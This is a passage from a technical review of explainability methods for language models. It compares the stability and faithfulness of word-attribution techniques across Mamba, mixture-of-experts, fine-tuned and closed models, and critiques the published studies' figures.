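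The decoders' apparent stability may also come from the rule for ties, though this is a conjecture that Zhang and colleagues did not test. They suggest choosing the leftmost word when several are equally important. Suppose a decoder's probability for "positive" is 1.000 whichever word is missing from a long review. Every word then has an importance of 0, so the first word is chosen both before and after the edit. The explanation counts as perfectly stable although it contains no information. An encoder whose probability varies between 0.9991 and 0.9993 has no ties, so a trivial edit can reorder its words. If the software compares positions, ties would also explain how the decoders kept the same top position in 80% of the word-deletion cases, since deleting other words never moves the first word.

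Two other checks in the study don't settle this. The five most important words overlapped more for decoders (0.85 to 0.89) than for encoders (about 0.6), but ties would raise that figure too if the same rule selected the first five words. A comparison with LIME, which was even less stable than leave-one-out, covered only BERT on SST-2, so it doesn't show that decoders would be more stable with a different attribution method. Reporting the share of tied texts for each model would be more informative.

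Even if models do differ in the stability of their attributions, that doesn't show a difference in faithfulness. A method that always highlighted the first word would be very stable but useless. If a typo in "superb" makes a model rely on "moving" instead, a faithful attribution has to change. Zhang and colleagues make the same distinction in their limitations, but they still recommend the 70-billion-parameter decoder for audits and compliance. Their results don't yet justify using it at 636 times the cost of BERT.

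### Attention in a model without attention

Unlike leave-one-out, methods that use a network's internal signals may need rebuilding for a new architecture, and then "the same method" no longer means quite the same calculation. Mamba is a good example. Each of its state-space layers updates a running summary h and computes an output y from it:

h_t = A_t h_{t−1} + B_t x_t

y_t = C_t h_t

A_t determines how much of the old summary survives, B_t how much of the new token enters, and C_t what the layer reads out. All three depend on the input. There are no attention weights, but Ali, Zimerman and Wolf (2024), in *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models*, showed that the layer contains an equivalent. Substituting each summary into the next gives

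y_i = Σ_j α_ij x_j, where α_ij = C_i A_i A_{i−1} … A_{j+1} B_j

The sum runs over tokens up to position i. If B and C are 1 and A_2 is 0.8, the second output is 0.8x_1 + x_2, so the hidden attention weights are 0.8 and 1. Unlike ordinary attention weights, they needn't sum to 1 and can be negative. There are also far more of them. A very small Mamba image model has 384 channels per layer, each with its own weights, while a similar transformer has three attention heads per layer.

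Averaging these weights over channels lets an analyst apply attention rollout to Mamba. Ali and colleagues also built Mamba-Attribution, which multiplies the averaged weights by gradients so that the result depends on the class. They compared both methods with their transformer counterparts on image classifiers by blacking out pixels and measuring accuracy. The first two pairs of columns give the area under the accuracy curve. The last pair, calculated from their figures, gives the second area minus the first.

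| Method | Highest-scored pixels first (lower is better): Mamba / transformer | Lowest-scored first (higher is better): Mamba / transformer | Difference (higher is better): Mamba / transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 17.3 / 20.7 | 34.0 / 40.8 | 16.8 / 20.1 |
| Rollout | 18.8 / 20.6 | 41.9 / 43.5 | 23.1 / 22.9 |
| Attention with gradients | 16.6 / 15.4 | 39.6 / 48.1 | 23.0 / 32.7 |

When the most important pixels were blacked out first, Mamba's accuracy fell faster with two of the three methods, which by itself would indicate better explanations. But its accuracy also fell faster when the least important pixels were blacked out first, which should do little harm. Ali and colleagues suggest that Mamba may be more sensitive to black patches. Subtracting one area under the accuracy curve from the other cancels damage common to both orders, and Mamba's lead then disappears for raw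 attention and nearly disappears for rollout.

They state that such tests are for comparing attribution methods on one model, not for deciding which model is more explainable. They ran similar tests on IMDB reviews with Mamba and BERT, which had comparable accuracy. They plotted the two models separately because the logits had different scales and random changes to the text affected the models differently.

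### New propagation rules for Mamba

LRP needs more extensive repairs than attention rollout does. Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues (2024), in *MambaLRP*, started from input times gradient, which is equivalent to the basic LRP rule, and looked for the steps at which the total relevance changes. They found three in each Mamba block:

| Step | Calculation | New rule |
|---|---|---|
| Activation function | y = x × σ(x) | Treat σ(x) as a constant. |
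| State-space layer | h_t = A_t h_{t−1} + B_t x_t, y_t = C_t h_t | Treat A_t, B_t and C_t as constants. |
| Gate | y = z_A × z_B | Give each factor half of the relevance. |

The activation function multiplies x by σ(x), a number between 0 and 1 that grows with x. At x = 2, the output is 1.76, but input times gradient assigns 2.18 because it also includes the growth of σ. The gate multiplies the state-space output by another signal from the same input, and input times gradient counts this product twice, as it did the 4 in "not bad". The new rules remove both errors. To implement them, an analyst only has to block the gradient through the terms treated as constants, so one backward pass is enough, as with AttnLRP.

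In the two-token example, with both inputs equal to 1, the rule for the state-space layer gives the first token 0.8 and the second 1, the same values as the hidden attention weights. The second token may also have set A_2 to 0.8, which determines how much of the first token is kept, but the rule gives it no credit for this. The rule could therefore understate the influence of a word such as "but" that makes the model discard the preceding clause.

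Rezaei Jafari and colleagues fine-tuned Mamba models with 130 million, 1.4 billion and 2.8 billion parameters on four text datasets. They masked tokens from the lowest-scored up and from the highest-scored down, and subtracted the second area under the logit curve from the first. MambaLRP had the highest score for every model and dataset. These are some of the results for SST-2 and for short biographies labelled by medical occupation, where a random ranking scores about 0:

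| Method | SST-2, 1.4B | SST-2, 2.8B | Biographies, 1.4B | Biographies, 2.8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input times gradient | −0.11 | −0.04 | −0.63 | −1.43 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.22 | 0.32 | 1.07 | 1.94 |
| Mamba-Attribution | 0.63 | 0.34 | 3.01 | 5.33 |
| LRP without the Mamba rules | 0.96 | 0.82 | 3.46 | 5.31 |
| MambaLRP | 1.25 | 1.16 | 4.23 | 7.08 |

Input times gradient did no better than chance on SST-2 and worse than chance on the biographies. Someone who used it to compare Mamba with another architecture could have concluded that Mamba's predictions are hard to explain, even though better rules for the same backward pass work well. The larger model's logits may also have a different scale from the smaller model's, so the rise from 4.23 to 7.08 on the biographies doesn't show that the larger model's attributions are more faithful.

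Most of the improvement came from the state-space rule. Without it, the smallest model's score on SST-2 fell from 1.98 to 0.58. Leaving out the gate rule lowered the score to 1.72, and leaving out the activation rule lowered it to 1.94. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues also tried treating one of the gate's factors as a constant, which also conserves total relevance. That version scored 1.58, lower than with no gate rule. Checking whether relevance was conserved helped find where the method went wrong, but conserving it didn't guarantee a better ranking.

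Rezaei Jafari and colleagues used LRP to compare how far back Mamba-130M, Llama 2 and Llama 3 look when summarising passages of up to about 8,000 tokens. Llama 2's relevant tokens were spread most evenly across the text. But beyond 4,096 tokens, the length it was trained on, Llama 2 produced repetitive nonsense, and the distant tokens with high scores were mostly line breaks and a start-of-text marker. Llama 3 used more of the middle of the passage than Mamba did, but it was also about 60 times larger. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues leave open how much of the pattern comes from size and training data.

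They also compare gender bias. In biographies of nurses, gendered words made up 5.8% of the five highest-scored tokens for Mamba-130M, compared with 6% for RoBERTa, 11% for T5 and 24% for GPT-2. They conclude that Mamba depends less on gendered words than the other three models, but the gap between Mamba and RoBERTa is negligible. The figures for the other three also come from an earlier study, which may have computed attributions differently.

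### Networks that switch along the path

Integrated gradients can be applied unchanged to a mixture-of-experts model, but the method's guarantee that the scores add up to the change in output no longer holds. For example, a network might have a single input x and two experts. When x is below ½, the router uses the first expert, which returns x. Otherwise it uses the second, which returns x + 2. As x goes from 0 to 1, the output goes from 0 to 3. The gradient is 1 on both sides of the switch, so integrated gradients gives x a score of 1 and misses the jump of 2. Using more steps doesn't help, because the jump has no gradient.

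Nguyen measured the size of this error in OLMoE. His residual is the gap between the sum of the scores and the real change in the target score, as a percentage of that change. He computed it for 60 questions, first letting the router choose experts afresh at every step and then freezing the choice it had made for the real input. These are the medians:

| Steps | Routing recomputed | Routing frozen |
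|---|---|---|
| 50 | 121% | 37% |
| 200 | 47% | 17% |

With recomputed routing, the residual was 56% at 20 steps and rose and fell unpredictably as the number of steps increased. Freezing the routing reduced it on all 60 questions at 50 steps and on 57 of them at 200 steps. The code gave nearly exact scores on a linear model, so a programming error is unlikely to explain the residual. Small trials on Mixtral and a Qwen mixture-of-experts model also produced large, unstable residuals. Freezing the routing changed these substantially, but they did not settle at a low value with either frozen or recomputed routing.

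Freezing the routing leaves out the effect of switching experts, and the residual doesn't measure this omission. In the two-expert example, using the second expert throughout makes the output go from 2 to 3. The score of 1 is now complete, but only because the change it explains no longer includes the jump between experts. An attribution with frozen routing describes how the selected experts used the input, but not why the router selected them. If a word matters mainly because it sends a token to a different expert, freezing the routing can hide its influence.

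Nguyen also tested Steerling-8B, a diffusion language model that starts from masked positions and gradually fills them in. This model also makes discrete choices, about which positions to fill first, but the attribution replays the order from the original generation, so those choices stay fixed along the path. The base version's residual fell from 97% with one step to 18% with 256. The instruction-tuned version's residual fell from 128% to 13% with 2,048 steps, with small rises on the way. More steps therefore reduced the residual overall, as the theory of integrated gradients predicts for a smooth function.

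The two models also differ in size, training data and design, so Nguyen compares only the shape of the curves and doesn't claim to have isolated the effect of diffusion. An ordinary decoder without experts would be a useful control, since it generates from left to right like OLMoE but has no routing that can switch. A developer can't use the residual to judge which architecture has better attributions, since OLMoE's rankings usually beat random ones despite its residual.

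## Comparisons across training regimes, sizes and model families

Two models with the same architecture can rely on different words in the same text, because different training gives them different weights. To study this, researchers train copies of one pretrained network in different ways and apply the same attribution methods to each copy. Basu and Chakraborty couldn't make this comparison for the base model with the highest win rate in their study, because they hadn't tested an instruction-tuned version of it.

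### Fine-tuned and instruction-tuned Gemma

In *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024) compared two versions of Gemma-2b, a decoder with 2 billion parameters. They fine-tuned one separately on SST-2, IMDB and AG News. The other was the published instruction-tuned version, which they prompted to classify the texts without further training.

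Their test rewrites the highlighted words instead of deleting them, so the classifier should always receive a fluent text. A second language model, the editor, does the rewriting. If the classifier labels a review positive, the test has four steps:

1. Compute contrastive attributions for "positive" over "negative".
2. Mask the 10% of tokens with the highest scores.
3. Give the editor the masked review and the label "negative", and have it fill the gaps to match that label.
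4. If the classifier still predicts "positive", mask another 10% and repeat, up to a limit of 50%.

An attribution method's score is the average share of tokens masked when the label changes, and a text whose label never changes counts as 50%. A lower score is better, because a method that finds the words the classifier relied on should let the editor change the label with fewer edits.

Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh used 200 texts per dataset and three editors, GPT-J and two sizes of Pythia. The table averages their results over the editors:

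| Method | SST-2, fine-tuned | SST-2, instruction-tuned | IMDB, fine-tuned | IMDB, instruction-tuned | AG News, fine-tuned | AG News, instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 33.9 | 41.4 | 31.3 | 42.8 | 43.6 | 44.5 |
| Input times gradient | 41.0 | 43.2 | 36.3 | 41.6 | 43.3 | 43.4 |
| Leave-one-out | 35.2 | 41.1 | 33.3 | 43.2 | 42.6 | 43.3 |
| Integrated gradients | 45.1 | 44.7 | 43.4 | 43.5 | 44.8 | 43.2 |
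| KernelSHAP | 45.0 | 43.7 | 43.8 | 43.5 | 44.9 | 42.9 |
| Random scores | 45.0 | 44.6 | 43.2 | 45.8 | 44.7 | 43.1 |

On the fine-tuned model, the gradient norm did best on IMDB and SST-2, and leave-one-out did best on AG News. On the instruction-tuned model, input times gradient beat the gradient norm on IMDB, and leave-one-out did best on SST-2 with only two of the three editors. No method consistently beat random scores on AG News. KernelSHAP had a small lead there only because of its results with GPT-J as the editor, and it did slightly worse than random with the other two.

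The methods' advantage over random scores changed more between models than their order did. On the two review datasets, the best method in the table beat random scores by 11 to 12 points on the fine-tuned model, but by only about 4 points on the instruction-tuned one. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh conclude that attribution methods are generally less effective on models without task-specific fine-tuning. This is plausible, but the limit of 50% compresses the results, because a text whose label would have changed at 60% counts the same as one whose label would never have changed.

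The poor results for integrated gradients and KernelSHAP may come from the way Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh made them contrastive. For these two methods, they rescaled each label's vector of scores to the same length before subtracting. Suppose two words score 4 and 1 for "positive", and 2 and 0.5 for "negative". Subtracting directly gives 2 and 0.5, but after rescaling, the two vectors are identical, so the difference is 0 for both words. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh also used only five steps for integrated gradients, while its inventors recommend at least 20.

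For the instruction-tuned model, altered texts were out of distribution much less often when editors rewrote them than when words were deleted or masked. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh counted an altered SST-2 sentence as out of distribution if the classifier gave it a lower likelihood than 99% of the original sentences. When they used the gradient norm to choose which words to change, 1% to 8% of the editors' texts were out of distribution, compared with 20% of texts with deletions and 95% of texts with masks. For the fine-tuned model, the rate was about 1% or less however they altered the text.

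They interpret the low rates as a sign that fine-tuning makes a model resilient to damaged text. However, they also cite evidence that fine-tuning makes a model worse at recognising unusual text. If the fine-tuned classifier no longer distinguishes a sentence full of masks from an ordinary one, its likelihoods can't be used to show that such sentences are harmless.

The editor is given the label it has to produce, so it can change the prediction by replacing an unimportant word with "awful". An attribution method can therefore score well by choosing places where a new word would have a large effect, even if the original word had little effect on the prediction.

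### Which layers training changes

In *GECOBench*, Wilming, Schulze and colleagues (2024) varied training more finely by updating different parts of BERT. They took 1,610 sentences from Wikipedia's plot summaries of popular books and wrote a female, a male and a non-binary version of each. For example, "She touches the heart of her Aunt" becomes "He touches the heart of his Uncle". The model has to identify the version, and only the altered words carry information about it because the other words are the same in all three. In a harder variant, they changed only the words that refer to the subject, so "Aunt" stayed the same.

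The explanation score is the share of the total attribution that falls on the altered words:

mass accuracy = Σ_j s_j h_j

where s_j is the score of word j, scaled so that all the scores are non-negative and sum to 1, and h_j is 1 for an altered word and 0 for any other. If "She" gets 0.9 and the remaining 0.1 goes to unaltered words, mass accuracy is 0.9, even though "her" gets nothing. Wilming and colleagues chose this measure because a model may need only one of the informative words.

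They trained BERT in four ways and also tested it without further training. For comparison, they trained a small network with one attention layer from scratch. These are the percentages of test sentences that each model classified correctly:

| Model | Parts updated | All gendered words changed | Only the subject's words changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | none | 65.2 | 56.6 |
| BERT | classification layer | 98.7 | 90.2 |
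| BERT | classification layer, embeddings from scratch | 99.8 | 96.6 |
| BERT | classification layer, embeddings fine-tuned | 99.8 | 97.4 |
| BERT | classification layer, embeddings and attention fine-tuned | 99.7 | 98.8 |
| One-layer network | everything, from scratch | 99.5 | 85.1 |

Updating the embeddings improved the explanation scores most, whether Wilming and colleagues fine-tuned them or trained them from scratch. When all gendered words changed, both of these versions beat the one with only a new classification layer. They also beat the version with fine-tuned attention layers, so training more of the network didn't always help. The one-layer network scored much higher than any version of BERT with almost every attribution method. Integrated gradients scored best for all the BERT versions, and input times gradient scored best for the one-layer network.

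Wilming and colleagues attribute the lower scores to gender bias from BERT's pretraining. A model that has learnt to associate "kitchen" with women may use that word even though it is useless for this task, and updating the embeddings could weaken the association. The benchmark would then be a good test of whether a model relies on irrelevant words, but mass accuracy would be a poor measure of attribution quality, because a faithful attribution has to highlight "kitchen" if the model uses it, and this lowers the score. A low score could therefore come from a biased model with faithful attributions or an unbiased model with bad ones.

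One of their reference methods scores each word by its covariance with the label in the data, without using the model, yet no attribution method beat it. Mass accuracy therefore measures whether the highlighted words are informative about the label, not whether the model used them.

The trained models were equally accurate only when all gendered words changed. When only the subject's words changed, accuracy ranged from 85.1% to 98.8%, and these differences in accuracy may account for some of the difference in explanation scores. Scores also can't be compared between the two tasks, because the number of altered words differs. An explanation that scores all seven words of the example equally has a mass accuracy of 3/7 if "She", "her" and "Aunt" count as altered, but 2/7 if only "She" and "her" do.

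### Training a model to accept missing words

Developers can also train a model in a way that makes removal tests more meaningful. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* does this by masking random words while fine-tuning a model such as RoBERTa. Masks are then a normal part of the model's input, so a fall in probability after masking "superb" is less likely to come from the mask itself.

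Even if a model was trained on masked text, a removal test can produce inputs unlike those in its training, because training masks words at random and the test masks the most informative ones. If a 20-word review contains three words of praise and training masks three words at random, the chance of masking exactly those three is 1 in 1,140. Training will have included many reviews with three masked words, but few with all the praise masked and everything else intact.

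*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* extends this idea from fine-tuning to pretraining. Its developer, Guide Labs, trained Steerling-8B by masking each token with a probability anywhere from 0 to 1 and having the model restore the original text. Guide Labs defines an attribution as faithful for a given kind of intervention if it meets two conditions:

- Agreement: the scores predict the effect of the intervention to within a stated tolerance.
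- Validity: the model's training included inputs altered in this way.

Agreement requires |Δ − Δ̂| ≤ ξ, where Δ is the measured change in the logit, Δ̂ is the change the scores predict and ξ is the tolerance. Both conditions depend on the intervention, so an attribution can be faithful for masking one word but not for masking two.

For the phrase "not bad", for example, leave-one-out scores predict the effect of removing either word alone, but not the effect of removing both. Shapley values add up to the effect of removing both words, but they don't predict what happens when only one is removed. Training a model on masked text makes these removals valid interventions, but a single score per word still can't match the effects of all of them.

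Steerling-8B also has a layer of human-readable concepts between the network and its output. The logit is exactly the sum of the concepts' contributions and a remainder, so a concept's score directly gives the effect of changing it in that layer. This exactness does not extend to input words, because their effects still pass through the whole transformer.

Guide Labs trained models with and without the concept layer, across a thousandfold range of compute, to measure how much the layer reduces performance. It reports a small penalty that stays constant with scale, both for models that predict the next token and for models that restore masked text. Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of open models of similar size, which had used 2 to 16 times as much compute. Because the compute differed, that gap doesn't isolate the effect of making the model interpretable.

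The penalty compares models with and without concepts within one kind of training. It therefore leaves out any loss from choosing masked training over next-token prediction, which matters for input attribution. The improvements Guide Labs reports at larger scale are also about concepts, such as how accurately the model predicts them and how much of the output passes through them. They don't establish that word-level attributions improve with scale. Guide Labs ran all of these tests on its own models.

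### A correlation from three models

Models from different families differ in architecture, training data and size at once, so a general claim about them needs evidence from many models. Dehghani and colleagues' work on gSMILE shows how little we can conclude from comparing only a few. Like LIME, gSMILE alters words in the prompt and fits a linear surrogate, but it measures how much the meaning of the generated text changes.

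In *Explaining Large Language Models with gSMILE*, Dehghani, Aslansefat and colleagues (2025) applied the method to ten prompts. They decided which keywords were critical in each prompt, then measured how well the attributions separated those keywords from the other words. They scored this by AUROC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They also measured stability, which is the overlap between the important words before and after a trivial addition to the prompt.

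| Model | Published accuracy | AUROC | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.62 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.45 |
| Claude 2.1 | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.44 |

Dehghani and colleagues report a correlation of 0.994 between accuracy and AUROC, which they take as evidence that attribution faithfulness can serve as a practical proxy for a model's reliability. But two of the three models have the same AUROC, so the correlation mostly reflects Claude 2.1 scoring higher on both measures. With only three points, a correlation of 0.994 has a p-value of about 0.07. The same calculation with stability gives a correlation of about −0.45, which would suggest that more accurate models have worse attributions. The researchers also chose the keywords themselves, so AUROC measures plausibility here, not faithfulness.

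### Open models as stand-ins for closed ones

A developer who can't inspect a closed model may study an open one instead and assume that both use the same evidence. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption at Meta with eleven models: four Llama models, four Qwen models, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Their main dataset was BoolQ, with 3,270 questions that the models had to answer "true" or "false" from a passage.

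The target score is the log-odds of the two answers:

ℓ(x) = log p("true") − log p("false")

Chlenski and colleagues computed leave-one-out attributions for every sentence, including the question and the instructions, which took 27,516 deletions per model. They measured agreement between two models by r², the share of the variation in one model's attributions that a straight-line fit to the other's explains. If one model scores three sentences 1, 2 and 3 and another scores them 2, 4 and 6, r² is 1. A difference in the scale of two models' logits therefore doesn't affect r².

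Across all 55 pairs of models, median r² was 0.72 for predictions and 0.45 for attributions. For pairs of one open and one closed model, the medians were 0.67 and 0.40. The table includes the other benchmarks. In WinoGrande, the model chooses which of two options fills a blank. In ANLI, it judges whether one text implies another, and in RACE it answers reading questions with four possible answers. The figures for ANLI and RACE use a related coefficient for tasks with more than two answers, so they aren't directly comparable with r².

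| Test | Predictions | Attributions |
|---|---|---|
| BoolQ, removing sentences | 0.72 | 0.45 |
| BoolQ, removing words | 0.72 | 0.17 |
| WinoGrande | 0.22 | 0.15 |
| ANLI, first round | 0.53 | 0.31 |
| RACE | 0.79 | 0.33 |

An open model is therefore a much better guide to the sentences a closed model used than to the words. Random variation between runs doesn't explain the low agreement. Chlenski and colleagues repeated the BoolQ experiment five times and calculated that if noise were the only source of disagreement, r² would be at least 0.91 for every pair.

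Some of the r² of 0.45 comes from the layout of the prompt. Removing the question makes most models less likely to give their original answer, so the question gets similar attributions across models whatever the passage contains. Chlenski and colleagues shuffled one model's attributions among sentences with the same role and position, from prompts on which both models gave the same answers. The r² was still 0.18 after shuffling. For sentences in the passage alone, it was 0.40 before shuffling and 0.02 after, so the 0.40 is better evidence than the 0.45 that the models use the same content.

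### When both models answer correctly

Chlenski and colleagues summarise their results by writing that models that agree on an answer often disagree on the reasons. Their more detailed figures weaken this contrast:

| Questions included | Predictions | Attributions |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.72 | 0.45 |
| Correct answer "true" | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| Correct answer "false" | 0.41 | 0.43 |
| Both models right | 0.88 | 0.59 |
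| Both right, correct answer "true" | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| Both right, correct answer "false" | 0.20 | 0.51 |

On questions that both models answer correctly and that have the same correct answer, the models agree more on attributions than on predictions. For example, two models might have log-odds near 10 for every true statement and near −10 for every false one, with small, unrelated variations around those values. The r² between their log-odds is close to 1 over all the questions, because the values form two distant clusters, but close to 0 among the true statements alone. Attributions don't cluster in this way, because subtracting two log-odds for the same question cancels any constant difference between true and false statements.

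The prediction figure of 0.72 thus mostly measures whether two models give the same answers, and it isn't on the same scale as the 0.45. Restricting the questions to those that both models answer correctly also narrows the range of log-odds, which tends to lower r² for predictions. Neither comparison shows whether models agree more on answers or on reasons. Agreement on predictions is still useful for choosing a stand-in, because the pairs that agreed most on predictions were nearly always those that agreed most on attributions (rank correlation 0.94).

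### Size, family and instruction tuning

Attributions agreed only slightly more within model families than between them, with a median r² of 0.49 compared with 0.44. The highest value, 0.83, was for Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B, which are the same size. Qwen 2.5 7B and 14B reached 0.56. The smallest model, Qwen 2.5 0.5B, agreed unusually poorly with the others, including larger Qwen models. Zhang and colleagues found that larger decoders had more stable top words, but neither this nor the Qwen 2.5 0.5B result establishes that attributions become more faithful with size.

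Instruction tuning had a large effect on the target score itself. Chlenski and colleagues ran base and instruction-tuned Qwen models on 100 BoolQ questions. In the instruction-tuned models, the log-odds for true and false statements moved further apart as size increased. In the base models they stayed near 0 at every size, up to 32 billion parameters. Such a base model has little confidence to begin with, so a small effect from removing the sentences an attribution selected wouldn't show that it had chosen the wrong ones.

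### Similar attention, different effects

The models' attention patterns were much more alike than their attributions. When Chlenski and colleagues averaged attention over heads and layers, the median r² between two open models was 0.90, and even the smallest Qwen attended to much the same text as the larger ones. Yet one model's attention explained only 0.2% of the variation in another model's attributions.

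Attention weights are never negative, so it is fairer to test whether they predict the size of the effect, regardless of its direction. Over the whole prompt, attention explained 20% of the variation in the size of the effect, but part of that comes from the question, which gets the most attention and has the largest effect. Within the passage, attention explained 14%, or 11% after accounting for sentence length.

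Measuring how far the model's final hidden vector moved when a sentence was removed gave a better internal signal. Within the passage, this distance explained about 43% of the variation in the size of another model's attributions. It doesn't show the direction of the effect either. So if two models attend to the same sentences, a developer has little reason to conclude that those sentences affect both models' answers in the same way.

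### Finding the prompts where a stand-in works

Agreement between models varies widely across prompts, which an average doesn't show. Chlenski and colleagues used Qwen 2.5 14B to explain GPT-4o and ranked the prompts by how strongly a single sentence in the passage supported Qwen's answer. In the top third, the two models had the same most influential sentence 82% of the time. A randomly chosen sentence would have matched GPT-4o's 29% of the time, and the sentence sharing the most words with the question would have matched it 63% of the time. On the remaining prompts, the two models matched 47% of the time. Qwen's confidence in its answer did not help identify the prompts where both models had the same most influential sentence.

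The method works mainly for statements that the passage explicitly confirms. Qwen answered "true" to most of the prompts in the top third. A "false" answer often depends on something the passage leaves out, and removing sentences can't attribute an answer to missing text.

It also works badly for errors, which developers most often want to explain. When a closed model was wrong and Qwen was right, their top sentences matched only 40% to 49% of the time, even in the top third. The rate was 66% to 80% when Qwen gave the same wrong answer. A developer should therefore check that the stand-in makes the same error before using it to look for the cause.

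### Closed models without log-probabilities

These comparisons require the probabilities of both answers. The hosted models returned only the 19 most likely tokens, so when a model was nearly certain of "true", "false" could be missing from the list. Chlenski and colleagues left out such cases on BoolQ. When they instead replaced the missing values with a very low one, median agreement between the attributions of open and hosted models fell from 0.40 to 0.17, because the invented values dominated the comparison. The reported figures therefore exclude some cases where the hosted models were most confident.

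Chlenski and colleagues excluded the Claude and GPT-5 families because their APIs returned no log-probabilities, so their results don't show how well any open model represents these families. Testing an open model as a stand-in on an older model from the same provider gives weak evidence about the newer one, because family membership improved agreement so little.

Asking the closed model the same question repeatedly can't fully replace log-probabilities. If it answers "true" 100 times out of 100, the probability of "false" is probably below 3%, which puts the log-odds above about 3.5. GPT-4.1's log-odds on BoolQ could exceed 30, and removing a sentence could lower them from 30 to 10 without changing any sampled answer.

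A developer can still test individual explanations from a stand-in. If the open model ranks one sentence highest, the developer can remove that sentence from the closed model's prompt and check whether the answer changes more often than after removing a random sentence. A changed answer supports the explanation for that prompt, but an unchanged answer is inconclusive because the sentence may have affected only the model's confidence.

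Developers also need to repeat such checks, because providers can change a hosted model. Gemini gave identical outputs in all five of Chlenski and colleagues' repeat runs, but its attributions correlated at only 0.93 with those from about two months earlier.
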